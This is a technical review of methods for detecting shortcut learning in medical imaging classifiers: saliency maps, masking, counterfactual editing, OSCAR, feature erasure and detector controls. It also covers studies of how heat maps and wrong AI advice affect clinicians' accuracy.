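Diffuse attributes often leave localised traces that maps can show. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, 2024) notes that SHAP may miss scanner noise but finds visible objects such as pacemakers more easily. In eye photographs from three cameras, the maps highlighted the edges of the eye, where one camera's images contain text and another's have cropped borders. This could lead an auditor to suspect the camera. In the COVID-19 models, highlighted borders and shoulders pointed to differences in how staff had taken the films. Covering the text would leave other traces of the camera, such as its noise.

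Maps from networks trained to predict age or sex can give another hint, because they can show places where the attribute is visible but the disease is not. A pneumonia classifier has good reason to respond to the lower lungs, but hardly any to respond to the lower neck, which Yang and colleagues found highlighted for sex. If the classifier's maps highlighted the lower neck in many films of one sex, that would justify a closer look. The first ribs and the spine could be checked in the same way for age. These areas receive only part of the attribute's score, so a map that doesn't highlight them is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the attribute.

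A map without a clear focus can also be informative. *Multi-task Deep Learning of Myocardial Blood Flow and Cardiovascular Risk Traits* presents maps for networks that predict patient characteristics from PET scans of the heart. The map for sex highlighted the tip of the left ventricle, while the maps for diabetes and smoking were diffuse. Each map came from a single representative patient, so this is weak evidence. Achara and colleagues compared the contributions of different regions in chest radiographs and also found them very diffuse, but cautioned that this does not prove the shortcut itself is diffuse. The signs of an effusion appear in different places in different patients, and this alone can blur an average over many radiographs.

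Finally, groups of maps can differ in overall strength even when nobody can interpret their patterns. In the heartbeat study, 93% of the maps for women were mostly dark, meaning low importance throughout, compared with 60% for men. That network was trained to predict sex, so a difference was expected. In a disease classifier, a similar gap between men and women with the same diagnosis and equally severe disease would suggest that the classifier treats the sexes differently, although the maps would not show how.

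## Testing for cues that maps cannot show

The patch-swap test that exposed the markers in the COVID-19 classifiers needs a cue that can be cut out of one film and pasted into another, so it cannot test for a patient's sex or a scanner's noise. An auditor can instead hide the diseased region, edit one finding and see whether the model's other outputs change, compare maps across a whole dataset, or remove an attribute from the model's internal features. It makes sense to try these tests in that order because the first two need only the model's outputs, while the others need its internals, a record of each patient's sex or age, and sometimes newly trained models.

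### Hiding the diseased region

If a classifier still detects pneumonia when the lungs are blacked out, it is using something else. To check this, an auditor needs the finished model, labelled test images and an outline of the region where the disease appears. The public CheXmask collection has lung outlines, drawn by a neural network, for five radiograph datasets. The auditor calculates the AUROC on the full images, on images with the region blacked out, and on images with everything except the region blacked out. Both masked tests are worth repeating with a rectangle instead of the exact outline, because the outline reveals the shape of the lungs, and an effusion can change that shape.

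Sourget and colleagues applied this test to five findings in 93,203 radiographs from PadChest. They trained a separate DenseNet-121 on the full images and on each of four masked versions, then tested every model on every version. When a rectangle hid the lungs in both the training and the test images, the AUROC was still 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion. A logistic regression that used only the patient's birth year, sex and projection reached 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.72 for effusion. The image outside the rectangle therefore contains more information about the diagnosis than these three attributes do.

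Models trained on films without lungs can show which shortcuts the data contain, but not which ones an ordinary model uses. To find that out, the team used masked images to test the model trained on full ones. For all five findings, it did better on films without lungs than on films showing only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, its AUROC for pneumonia, effusion and atelectasis was close to 0.5 or lower. Lungs on a black background are unlike anything in the training data. This could explain part of the failure, but not the model's success on films without lungs, which also contained an unfamiliar black area.

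Some disease may remain visible outside the mask, such as an effusion, which collects between the lung and the chest wall. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to read 75 images, three for each combination of finding and masking. The images without lungs contained 35 cases of the five conditions, and the resident found two. One was an enlarged heart, which a mask of the lungs leaves in view. The test used only one reader and a small sample, but the result makes it unlikely that the model relied mainly on leftover signs of disease.

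The test can't find a shortcut that lies inside the masked region. Sourget and colleagues also trained models to detect glaucoma in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Glaucoma damages the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Models that saw only the disc had an AUROC of 0.78, and models that saw everything else had 0.58 with an exact mask and 0.44 with a rectangular one, as one would expect without a shortcut. But when the team slightly enlarged the visible area in only one class of images, the AUROC of the disc-only model rose to 1.0. The model was responding to disc size, which varies between populations and is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. The sharp edge of the mask also makes disc size easier to measure than in an ordinary photograph, so the masking may have strengthened the shortcut. Using a mask of the same size for every patient would avoid this.

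High performance with the lungs blacked out also doesn't identify which cue the classifier uses. Text, wires, film borders, and traces of sex, projection and scanner type outside the lungs all remain in the image. Blacking out the borders as well would narrow the list of possible cues.

Training on the lungs alone does not solve the problem either. When Sourget and colleagues tested their models on full NIH radiographs, those trained only on exact lung cut-outs had AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.60. Those trained on images without lungs ranged from 0.51 to 0.63, and those trained on full images from 0.56 to 0.72. The comparison favors the last group, because the other two were trained without complete radiographs.

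### Editing one finding and watching the others

An auditor can run a more specific test by using an image generator to add one disease to a normal radiograph, then checking whether the model's scores for unrelated diseases also change. Besides the generator, this requires a set of normal radiographs and a model that scores several diseases.

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built such a program from two public components without further training. The user supplies a radiograph and a short prompt, such as the name of a disease. The program compresses the radiograph into a smaller grid of numbers, adds random noise, and removes the noise step by step while steering the result towards the prompt. It then expands the grid into a full image. Adding more noise lets the result differ more from the original radiograph. An edit takes less than two seconds on a consumer graphics card.

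Before using the edited films, the team had a board-certified radiologist and a resident read 800 of them without seeing the prompts. About 93% looked realistic. The requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of edits for six conditions: cardiomegaly, edema, effusion, pneumonia, hernia and lung mass. It was present in only 76% of edits for emphysema and 70% for lung nodules, so the team dropped these two.

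Cooke and colleagues then took films without findings, made six edited versions of each, and gave all seven images to four published models. For each output, they recorded how many percentile points the prediction rose in the model's ranking of patients. Adding one disease changed the predictions for all the others in every model. Ark+, a foundation model for chest radiographs, was the least affected, yet adding a lung mass raised its other predictions by 20 to 58 points. In another foundation model, ElixrB, predictions of pneumonia and edema rose by 58 to 75 points. The researchers conclude that the models treat any sign of illness as evidence for every disease.

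This conclusion depends on the generator changing only what the prompt asked for, but it often changed more. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the films edited to show edema, and in 35% to 50% of those edited to show any other condition. They saw edema in 46% of the films edited to show cardiomegaly. If a lung mass edit also enlarges the heart, a higher score for cardiomegaly is correct.

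Cooke and colleagues report median changes, which offer some protection. If, for example, 40% of the edited films had an enlarged heart and a faultless model raised its cardiomegaly score only for those, the scores for the other 60% would barely change and the median change would stay small. The median offers no protection for edema, where 92% of the hearts were enlarged. It also doesn't help if the generator enlarges most hearts slightly, too little for a radiologist to report but enough for a network to detect. The most convincing results are for pairs such as edema and hernia, which have no obvious reason to appear together.

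The generator might also leave invisible traces, as Cooke and colleagues acknowledge. It learned from one Boston hospital's films, most of them portable AP images, so an edit that adds pneumonia could also add the faint texture of a portable scanner. Cooke and colleagues compared each edited film with the original, so the measured change includes whatever the generator does to any film, regardless of the prompt. A useful control would be to run the same film through the generator with a neutral prompt and subtract the resulting change from the measured one.

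Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, include a control of this kind. Their edits also come from the audited classifier instead of a prompt. They compress an image x into a code, shift the code in the direction that lowers the classifier's output f, and expand it into an edited image x′. They then give both versions to a second classifier g, which detects some other attribute, and calculate

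relative change = [g(x′) − g(x₀)] / [f(x′) − f(x₀)]

Here x₀ is the image compressed and expanded without any edit, so changes caused by the compression cancel out. A value near 1 means the two classifiers respond to the same features, and a value near 0 means they don't. As a check, the researchers built a biased smile detector by adding 0.3 times the output of an eyebrow detector to that of a normal smile detector. In their example image, the relative change for eyebrows rose from 0.01 to 0.97.

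Cohen and colleagues used photographs of faces and birds, so the method still needs testing on radiographs. Its advantage is that nobody has to guess the cue before making the edit, but recognising it afterwards requires a second classifier that detects the cue or a person who can see it.

Generated films can also help correct a model. Cooke and colleagues trained a network on NIH films and edited versions of them. Its AUROC for edema on held-out NIH images was 0.901, compared with 0.766 for a published network trained only on real NIH films. The gains at other hospitals were smaller; at Stanford, for example, the AUROC for edema rose from 0.702 to 0.762. Because each edited film showed exactly one added disease, the network also wrongly learned to lower its score for one disease when another was present.

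RoentMod can test whether a classifier relies on other diseases, but not whether it relies on sex or scanner type. Changing sex or scanner type in an image requires a generator built for that purpose, like the one that changed the view in the effusion experiment. Wider changes make it harder to verify that nothing else in the image changed.

### Comparing maps over a whole dataset

Sex is hard to edit in an image, but a network can easily learn to recognise it. Achara and colleagues use such a network as a reference in their method, OSCAR (Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution Representations). If a disease classifier uses sex as a shortcut, its maps should resemble a sex predictor's maps more than an unbiased disease classifier's maps do. This difference may be detectable across a thousand pairs of maps, although any single pair is too noisy to show it.

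The auditor needs the audited model, data with a record of each patient's sex, and two newly trained networks. One is a balanced model, which learns the same disease from data in which it is equally common in men and women. The other predicts sex. The comparison has four steps:

1. Compute a map for every test image with each of the three networks.
2. Divide each map into regions, such as squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and rank the regions by their average score.
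3. Take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one list of ranks per network.
4. Correlate the audited model's list with the sex predictor's list, after removing what the balanced model's list can explain.

The last step uses a partial correlation. If T, S and B are the lists for the audited model, the sex predictor and the balanced model, and r is the ordinary correlation between two lists, then

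ρ = (r_TS − r_TB × r_SB) / √[(1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²)]

Suppose r_TB is 0.6 and r_SB is 0.5. If r_TS is 0.8, ρ is 0.72, so the audited model and the sex predictor are far more similar than their shared similarity to the balanced model would explain. If r_TS is 0.3, ρ is zero.

For the chest experiment, Achara and colleagues trained the audited model on 10,000 AP films from CheXpert. Almost all of the 5,000 women had an effusion and almost none of the 5,000 men did, with 25 exceptions in each group. The partial correlation was 0.90 to 0.92 for a ResNet-50, depending on how the researchers divided the image, and 0.76 to 0.80 for a second network design. When they retrained the models with more exceptions to the pattern, up to 40% of the films, the correlation fell towards zero. In the brain experiment, nearly all the people with Alzheimer's disease in the training data were men. The partial correlation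 was 0.89 when the researchers used 95 anatomical regions instead of squares.

An earlier version of the method shows why the balanced model must be used correctly in the calculation. In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues (2025) subtracted the balanced model's ranks from both other lists and correlated the differences. For Alzheimer's classifiers trained on data with an artificial link to sex, the correlations ranged from 0.59 to 0.85. For race, they were 0.32 with one network design and 0.08 with another.

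But subtracting the same list from two others makes the differences correlate even when the original lists are unrelated. If the three lists are unrelated and each has variance σ², the differences T − B and S − B have a covariance of σ² and a variance of 2σ² each. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, which makes 0.59 unremarkable. When the researchers used a permutation test to allow for the shared list, only three of the six results remained significant. One of these was the race result of 0.08, which may have stood out because it was unusually low. OSCAR's partial correlation avoids the problem because it removes from each of the other lists only the part that can be predicted from the balanced list.

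#### Does OSCAR inherit the faults of its maps?

Achara and colleagues accept that OSCAR can be no better than the attribution method it uses. But OSCAR is less prone than a single map to one type of false alarm. If a method highlights white letters whatever the model has learned, it also highlights them for the balanced model, and the partial correlation removes most of the effect. OSCAR also uses ranks, so the scale of the scores and the choice of colours don't affect the result.

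It is harder to make up for information that the maps lack. A map shows where a network responds but not which property of the image it responds to, and averaging a thousand maps does not change that. The audited model and the sex predictor might both respond to the lower lungs, one to fluid and the other to breast tissue. A high partial correlation shows that the two networks respond to the same unusual places, which is only indirect evidence that they use the same cue there. If sex and disease affect exactly the same regions, or the cue is equally strong everywhere, the ranks contain little information about the shortcut. Grad-CAM, the default method in both studies, also discards regions that lower the score.

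The statistical test probably overstates the significance of the correlation as well. It shuffles the regions one by one and counts how often chance produces a correlation as large as the real one. But the software stretches the 49 cells of Grad-CAM's coarse grid over 196 squares, which by itself gives neighbouring squares similar ranks, and the shuffling removes that similarity.

Achara and colleagues provide a better check by using the results to correct the models. They reduced the influence of regions that matched the sex predictor and increased the influence of regions that matched the balanced model. For a network that recognised hair colour in photographs and used gender as a shortcut, accuracy in the worst-performing of the four groups rose from 21% to 75%. For the chest models, worst-group accuracy rose from 26% to 30% with one network and fell from 35% to 33% with the other. The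 method found a place to intervene on faces but not on radiographs, as one would expect if the cue to sex is spread across the chest.

An accuracy of 26% in one group already reveals the shortcut. Anyone who knows the patients' sex can measure the classifier's accuracy separately for men and women with and without the disease, without maps or extra networks. OSCAR adds information about where the cue lies, but very little on chest radiographs.

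#### Clustering as an alternative

Clustering the maps requires neither a record of sex nor a balanced model, so an auditor can try it without suspecting a particular cue. *Ensuring medical AI safety* used this method to find planted circles and real rulers in skin images, and also tested a diffuse cue. The researchers brightened some of the radiographs with cardiomegaly and trained a network on them. Clustering the images by their relevance scores exposed the brightened films, but clustering the network's neurons did not clearly show them. A person who compares the whole films in such a cluster may notice that they are all pale, which a single map would not reveal.

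The cluster can then be used to find more examples of the cue and to correct the model. *Ensuring medical AI safety* trains a linear classifier to separate the model's internal features for the suspicious images from its features for the others. The classifier's weights define a direction in the model's feature space, and each image's position along that direction measures how strongly the cue is present. Ranking X-rays this way for pacemakers revealed some that showed a pacemaker but weren't labeled as having one. To correct the model, the direction can be removed from the features whenever the model makes a prediction.

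This correction can also damage valid features that partly share the cue's direction. In the brightness experiment, accuracy on clean radiographs was 72% when the researchers removed the direction from every image, and 81% when they removed it only from images that seemed to contain the cue.

### Removing an attribute from the features

Erasure measures how much worse a model performs when it can no longer use a particular attribute. For each image, the auditor needs the model's internal features, the diagnosis, and a record of the attribute. The cue can be anywhere in the image and doesn't have to be visible to people.

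The basic version takes a few minutes of computing. To remove age, the auditor averages the features of patients aged 60 and over, subtracts the average for younger patients, and scales the result to a vector d of length 1. Each image's feature vector x then becomes

x̃ = x − (x · d) d

This deletes the part of x that points in the direction of age. A new linear classifier then learns to predict the disease from the altered features, and the change in AUROC measures how much the erasure reduces performance.

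A drop in accuracy after age information is removed has two possible explanations. The classifier may treat older patients as sicker, which is a shortcut. Or the disease may change the image in the same way as ageing, so removing age information also removes real signs of disease. For example, glaucoma and ageing both change the optic disc. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the second case an overlap and proposes a way to distinguish the two cases.

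Sharma pairs each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age differs by at most two years. Within these pairs, age and sex no longer predict the diagnosis, so a shortcut should cost nothing to remove. An overlap should still have a cost. Removing any direction can lower performance a little, so Sharma also reassigns ages and sexes to patients at random, repeats the erasure and subtracts the average result:

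excess = (cost in matched patients) − (average cost with reassigned ages and sexes)

A clearly negative excess indicates an overlap. To avoid depending on one lucky set of pairs, Sharma repeats the matching 20 times.

The study examined six foundation models, three for eye photographs and three for radiographs, in 12 combinations of model, disease and dataset. Erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC in all 12. The table shows one combination for each disease and dataset. RETFound is a foundation model for eye photographs, and DINOv2 learned from everyday images.

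| Disease and dataset | Model | Change in AUROC, all patients | Excess, matched on age | Excess, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glaucoma, ODIR-5K | RETFound | −0.022 | −0.008 | −0.0003 |
| Glaucoma, PAPILA | RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 | Too few pairs |
| Cardiomegaly, NIH | DINOv2 | −0.026 | −0.006 | 0.0000 |
| Effusion, NIH | DINOv2 | −0.022 | 0.000 | −0.0004 |

When Sharma matched on age alone, a small excess remained for cardiomegaly and for glaucoma in ODIR-5K, which an auditor could have mistaken for a biological effect. It disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. None of the 12 combinations showed an excess larger than 0.005, the smallest that the test can reliably detect, and Sharma concludes that each drop in performance is best explained as a shortcut.

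At an early layer of one DINOv2 model, erasing age and sex lowered the AUROC for cardiomegaly by 0.023 in matched patients, but erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes lowered it by about as much (0.024). Without this random control, half of the 12 combinations would have looked like overlaps after age matching.

#### How far to trust a cost of zero

Sharma identifies a shortcut by ruling out an overlap, so the conclusion is only as strong as the test's ability to detect one. Sharma measured this ability by planting an overlap, shifting the features of sick patients in the direction of age. In the eye photographs, the largest shift increased the full cost from 0.022 to 0.125, but the excess moved only from +0.001 to −0.007. The test therefore detected about 8% of the planted effect, compared with a little under half in radiographs. The retrained classifier can use other features to recover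 much of what the erasure removed, so the test could easily have missed a moderate overlap in the eye data. The PAPILA result is even weaker because it rests on 79 pairs.

The test can also make the opposite error. When Sharma planted a pure age shortcut, the test wrongly reported an overlap in three of six trials with DINOv2, but in none with RETFound.

Erasure may also leave the attribute in place, as it did when Kim and colleagues tried to remove sex, and this is a more serious problem for an audit. After Sharma tried to remove age from RETFound's features, a linear classifier could no longer detect it in ODIR-5K, but a small neural network could still tell whether a patient was 60 or older with an AUROC of 0.715, compared with 0.722 before the erasure. Achara and colleagues tried a similar erasure on their deliberately biased models, removing the one direction that best predicted sex.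 The predictions hardly changed, so an auditor who used only this test would have cleared the chest models, although they had learned from data in which sex almost determined the diagnosis.

The same chest models again show that encoding an attribute is weak evidence that a model relies on it. A linear classifier could predict sex from the biased ResNet-50's features with an AUROC of 0.924, and from the balanced model's features with an AUROC of 0.909.

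Sharma's test also trains its own disease classifier on the model's features, so the result applies to that classifier. A hospital's final product may behave differently, particularly after further training. When Sharma continued training part of RETFound on PAPILA, the AUROC for glaucoma stayed at about 0.83, but among healthy eyes, the correlation between the glaucoma score and the patient's age rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. An auditor without access to the features can calculate this correlation using only the model's scores and the patients' ages. It doesn't distinguish a shortcut from an overlap, but a large increase after an update is a good reason to test further.

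Matching works only if the data contain suitable pairs. In the SpurBreast training data, no slice with a tumour can be matched to a healthy slice from the same type of scanner, so the test would need other data in which each type of scanner had produced both kinds of slice.

### Detectors that flag everything

*SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts into a single program and evaluates 13 that work on a model's features. The control datasets contained artificial features generated from random numbers, with no difference between the demographic groups. Three of the methods flagged every one of these datasets. One looks for the main direction in which two groups differ, one looks for a small set of features that identifies the group, and one compares how often a classifier gives each group a positive result.

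When there are many features, chance differences between groups are larger than one might expect. Suppose two groups of 500 patients each have 512 random features, drawn from the same distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For each feature, the difference between the group averages has a variance of 1/500 + 1/500 = 0.004. Over 512 features this adds up to about 2.05, so the two averages lie about √2.05 ≈ 1.4 apart by chance alone. A detector that flags any distance between the averages will therefore flag even groups with no real difference.

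Excluding the three faulty methods changed the results on real data. For patients' sex in CheXpert, six to eight of the 13 methods raised an alarm, depending on the model, compared with three to five of the remaining ten. In MIMIC-CXR, the count fell from five or six of 13 to two or three of ten. An auditor who relied on a majority vote could have reached opposite conclusions before and after the control.

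Some methods instead missed real differences. Four raised no alarm on the artificial data even when Cajas and colleagues made the groups differ strongly. In MIMIC-CXR, a simple classifier could predict sex almost perfectly from one model's features, yet only six of the 13 methods flagged it, and three of those flag everything. An auditor can therefore learn little from the number of alarms without knowing how each method behaves with and without a shortcut. Cajas and colleagues add that an alarm shows only that the features encode an attribute, not that the model relies on it.

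Each test in the table needs its own control. The controls suggested for masking, editing and OSCAR extend the published studies, while Sharma's study already includes the one for erasure.

| Test | Cues it can find | Cues it is likely to miss | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the diseased region | Text, borders and devices outside the region; traces of sex, projection or scanner there, though without telling them apart | Anything inside the region, such as the size of the optic disc | The same size of mask for every patient, and a clinician who looks for leftover disease |
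| Edit one finding | Other diseases, and any attribute that the generator can change separately | Attributes that the generator can't change, or changes only together with others | The same film edited with a neutral prompt |
| Compare maps with OSCAR | A recorded attribute that affects particular places | Unrecorded attributes, and cues in the same places as the disease | A second balanced model in place of the audited one |
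| Cluster the maps | Unsuspected cues in a minority of images, including overall brightness | Cues in nearly every image of a class | A specialist's review of each cluster |
| Erase an attribute | A recorded attribute such as age or sex, wherever it appears in the image | Unrecorded attributes, and information that survives the erasure | Ages and sexes reassigned at random |

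## What a plausible map justifies, and how it affects clinicians

A plausible map highlights only regions that a clinician would consider relevant to the diagnosis, such as the lungs for pneumonia. Developers often present such maps as a sign that their model works as intended. These maps justify less reassurance the more often models that rely on shortcuts produce them too.

### What one plausible map changes

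Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of classifiers rely on a shortcut, and that a classifier without one gives a plausible map 90% of the time. If s is the chance of a plausible map from a classifier that relies on the shortcut, Bayes' rule gives

P(shortcut | plausible map) = 0.3s / (0.3s + 0.7 × 0.9)

| Shortcut | Chance of a plausible map (s) | Probability of the shortcut after a plausible map |
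|---|---|---|
| Localised, away from the disease (laterality marker) | 20% | 9% |
| Diffuse (scanner type) | 90% | 30% |
| Localised, on the diseased region (chest drain) | 95% | 31% |

A laterality marker lies well away from the lungs, so a classifier that relies on it rarely produces a plausible map. A plausible map is therefore good evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on the marker, but it is no evidence about whether the classifier relies on scanner type.

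A chest drain lies beside the collapsed lung, so even a map that correctly highlights the drain can look like a map of the pneumothorax. In the table, such a map slightly raises the probability of a shortcut.

Looking at more maps doesn't help with a diffuse cue such as the scanner. Each plausible map multiplies the odds of a shortcut by s / 0.9, which is 0.22 for the marker and exactly 1 for the scanner, so the odds of a scanner shortcut stay the same after any number of plausible maps.

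Auditors rarely know which kind of shortcut to expect. If the 30% is split equally between localised cues away from the disease and diffuse cues, a plausible map lowers the total to 21%, and diffuse cues account for 82% of that 21%. The next step should be a test for sex, age, projection or scanner type, because further maps would add little.

### Maps chosen for display

The calculation assumes that the auditor sees a random map, but readers of a research paper see maps that the researchers chose. The COVID-19 papers that DeGrave criticised for showing only one to three maps also lacked medical experts to interpret them. The selection can mislead even when researchers don't intend it to, because they will tend to pick a map that lines up neatly with the disease, since it makes a clearer figure.

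Suppose a model that relies on a marker gives plausible maps for 20% of images, and a model without the shortcut does so for 90%. The probability that three randomly chosen maps are all plausible is 0.2³, or 0.8%, for the first model and 0.9³, or 73%, for the second. If the probability of a shortcut was 30% beforehand, three such maps would lower it to about 0.5%. But if the researchers make 30 maps and print three plausible ones, they will find enough to print 96% of the time with the first model and almost always with the second. The three printed maps would then lower the probability only to 29%.

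These figures treat the images as independent, which makes the random sample look somewhat better than it is. Choosing which maps to show would have a large effect even without this assumption. A useful caption would state how many maps the researchers made, how they selected the ones shown, and what share of the full set looked plausible.

### Training a model to keep its map on the anatomy

If a plausible map indicates a sound model, training a model to produce plausible maps should help it perform well at other hospitals. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. They initially believed that maps could diagnose a model's failure to generalize.

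Their first task was to detect cardiomegaly in films from the NIH and PadChest collections. In the training data, 90% of the films with cardiomegaly came from PadChest, but in the test data 90% came from the NIH, so a model that used the collection as a shortcut would do badly on the test. The second task was to detect pneumonia, with projection as the shortcut. Of the films with pneumonia, 90% had one projection in the training data and 90% had the other in the test data.

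The researchers marked a relevant region in each film. For the heart it excluded the edges of the film, where the two collections differed visibly, and for pneumonia it consisted of boxes around the diseased areas. They then compared several ways of making a network ignore everything outside the region. One of these, GradMask, adds a penalty for steep gradients there:

loss = cross-entropy + λ ‖(1 − M) × ∂|z₁ − z₀|/∂x‖

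Here M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, z₁ and z₀ are the network's scores for disease and no disease, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An older method, RRR ("right for the right reasons"), penalises gradients in a similar way.

ActDiff works on the network's internal features h instead of its gradients:

loss = cross-entropy + λ ‖h(x) − h(x_M)‖

In x_M, the pixels outside the region are randomly shuffled, so the network has to compute nearly the same features with and without a meaningful background. Adversarial training has the same goal but adds a second network, trained to tell the two sets of features apart. As a simpler comparison, the team also trained networks only on images with shuffled backgrounds.

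All the networks received ordinary, complete films in the test. The table gives averages over ten trained copies. IoU measures how much the brightest part of the Integrated Gradients map overlaps the relevant region.

| Training method | Collection as shortcut: AUROC | Collection as shortcut: IoU | Projection as shortcut: AUROC | Projection as shortcut: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
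| Shuffled background | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

When the training data contained no shortcut, ordinary networks reached AUROCs of 0.93 for cardiomegaly and 0.76 for pneumonia. The AUROC of 0.20 is far below 0.5 because the link between projection and pneumonia was reversed in the test data, so the networks usually ranked patients without pneumonia above those with it.

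When the collection was the shortcut, ActDiff and GradMask improved both the AUROC and the maps. When projection was the shortcut, ActDiff raised the AUROC the most, from 0.20 to 0.68, but its maps overlapped less with the disease than before. GradMask's maps improved a little, yet its AUROC was no better than guessing. Across all the trained copies, Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between performance and map quality in either radiograph task. They now doubt that saliency maps can show whether a model has learned the peculiarities of its training data.

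Viviano and colleagues did find a strong correlation in an artificial task, where networks had to count crosses and a small box in one corner gave away the answer. This contrast fits the difference between localised and diffuse cues. The box appears only in the corner, so steering a network away from the corner removes the shortcut. Projection, however, also changes how the lungs and heart look, so a network can recognise it from inside the permitted region. Viviano and colleagues suggest that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be localised.

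Poor maps could also explain part of the result. Localisation benchmarks show that maps often miss a finding the model must be using, so a low IoU doesn't prove that a network relied on the background. The training sets were small and the reversals extreme, and the researchers call for tests in other settings before anyone rules out a relationship. Even so, a developer who has trained a model to give plausible maps can't cite those maps as evidence that the shortcut is gone.

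### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

Maps could still protect patients if clinicians used them to reject individual bad predictions. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and a chest radiograph. They judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

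Each participant first assessed two patients without AI. They then assessed six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one crudely biased model, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Its heat map came from a network trained to predict age and highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where low bone density shows. Such an implausible map ought to make a clinician suspicious.

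| Predictions shown | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps were about 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to +7.2. That range rules out a full recovery of the lost accuracy, but it is consistent with anything from slight harm to recovering two thirds of the loss.

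Jabbour explained that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. Someone who sees a map highlighting the bones has to realise that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, guess that the model may be responding to age, and disregard its prediction. Radiologists might find the first step easier, but the participants were not radiologists. In Adebayo and colleagues' user study with dog breeds, maps also left people undecided about a defective model they should have rejected.

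The experiment did not test a biased model with plausible maps. But if a map that highlights the wrong bones does little to help hospital clinicians, one that highlights the lungs for the wrong reason is unlikely to help them more.

### How readers respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence against it. Dratsch and colleagues measured it in 27 radiologists, who assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

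A picture in Medical Xpress (2023) shows that the interface had a heat map readers could turn on and off. Having this option did not prevent these errors, but without a comparison group, nobody can tell whether it reduced or increased them.

Wrong advice can also change where radiologists look. In another mammography experiment, AI prompts that wrongly cleared women with cancer lowered the readers' median sensitivity from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The readers also spent less time looking at the cancers. The experiment did not test explanations, but it suggests a weakness of heat maps. If a model misses a tumour, its map may have no bright spot there to draw the reader's attention.

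#### Marked regions and similar cases

Yi, Huang and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation using a simulated AI assistant. Local explanations pointed to an area of the image, as a saliency map does, while global ones gave more general reasons and showed similar images from earlier examinations. In the study, 220 physicians each read eight chest radiographs and could accept, change or reject the assistant's advice (AuntMinnie, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*). Of these physicians, 132 were radiologists (Health Imaging, *Are providers too trusting of AI's advice?*).

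The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) reports that when the advice was correct, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Physicians also tended to trust the advice more quickly with local explanations, whether or not it was right.

On these figures, local explanations raise accuracy by 7.5 points when the advice is correct and lower it by 2.5 when it is wrong. They therefore raise average accuracy if the AI is right more than a quarter of the time, as any usable system would be. But a shortcut concentrates a classifier's errors in particular patients. A pneumothorax classifier that relies on chest drains may be right for most patients but wrong for most of those with a pneumothorax who haven't yet received a drain. Marking a region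 would lower accuracy in that group, even though the overall average would still rise.

Physicians who aren't radiologists may benefit more from marked regions than radiologists do. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier experiment with 106 radiologists and 117 physicians from internal and emergency medicine. Its main result is the title of the published report, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. The benefit depended on the advice being correct, which a clinician can't assume when the model may be using a shortcut.

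#### A trial in which heat maps helped

Pesapane and colleagues (2026) report the strongest result in favour of heat maps, and AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes their study in detail. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammography examinations without AI, then with AI recommendations, and finally with both recommendations and Grad-CAM maps, with at least a month between sessions. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category on a scale of suspicion, to keep the errors believable.

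The radiologists saw half of the altered recommendations before making their own judgement and half after. When they saw the recommendation first, they followed the error in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) without maps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. When they judged first, they wrongly changed their judgement in 33.9% of readings without maps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced readers improved most, following the error in 41.7% of readings without maps and 20.0% with them when the recommendation came first. On examinations with unaltered recommendations, accuracy was 86.2% without AI and 90.1% with AI and maps.

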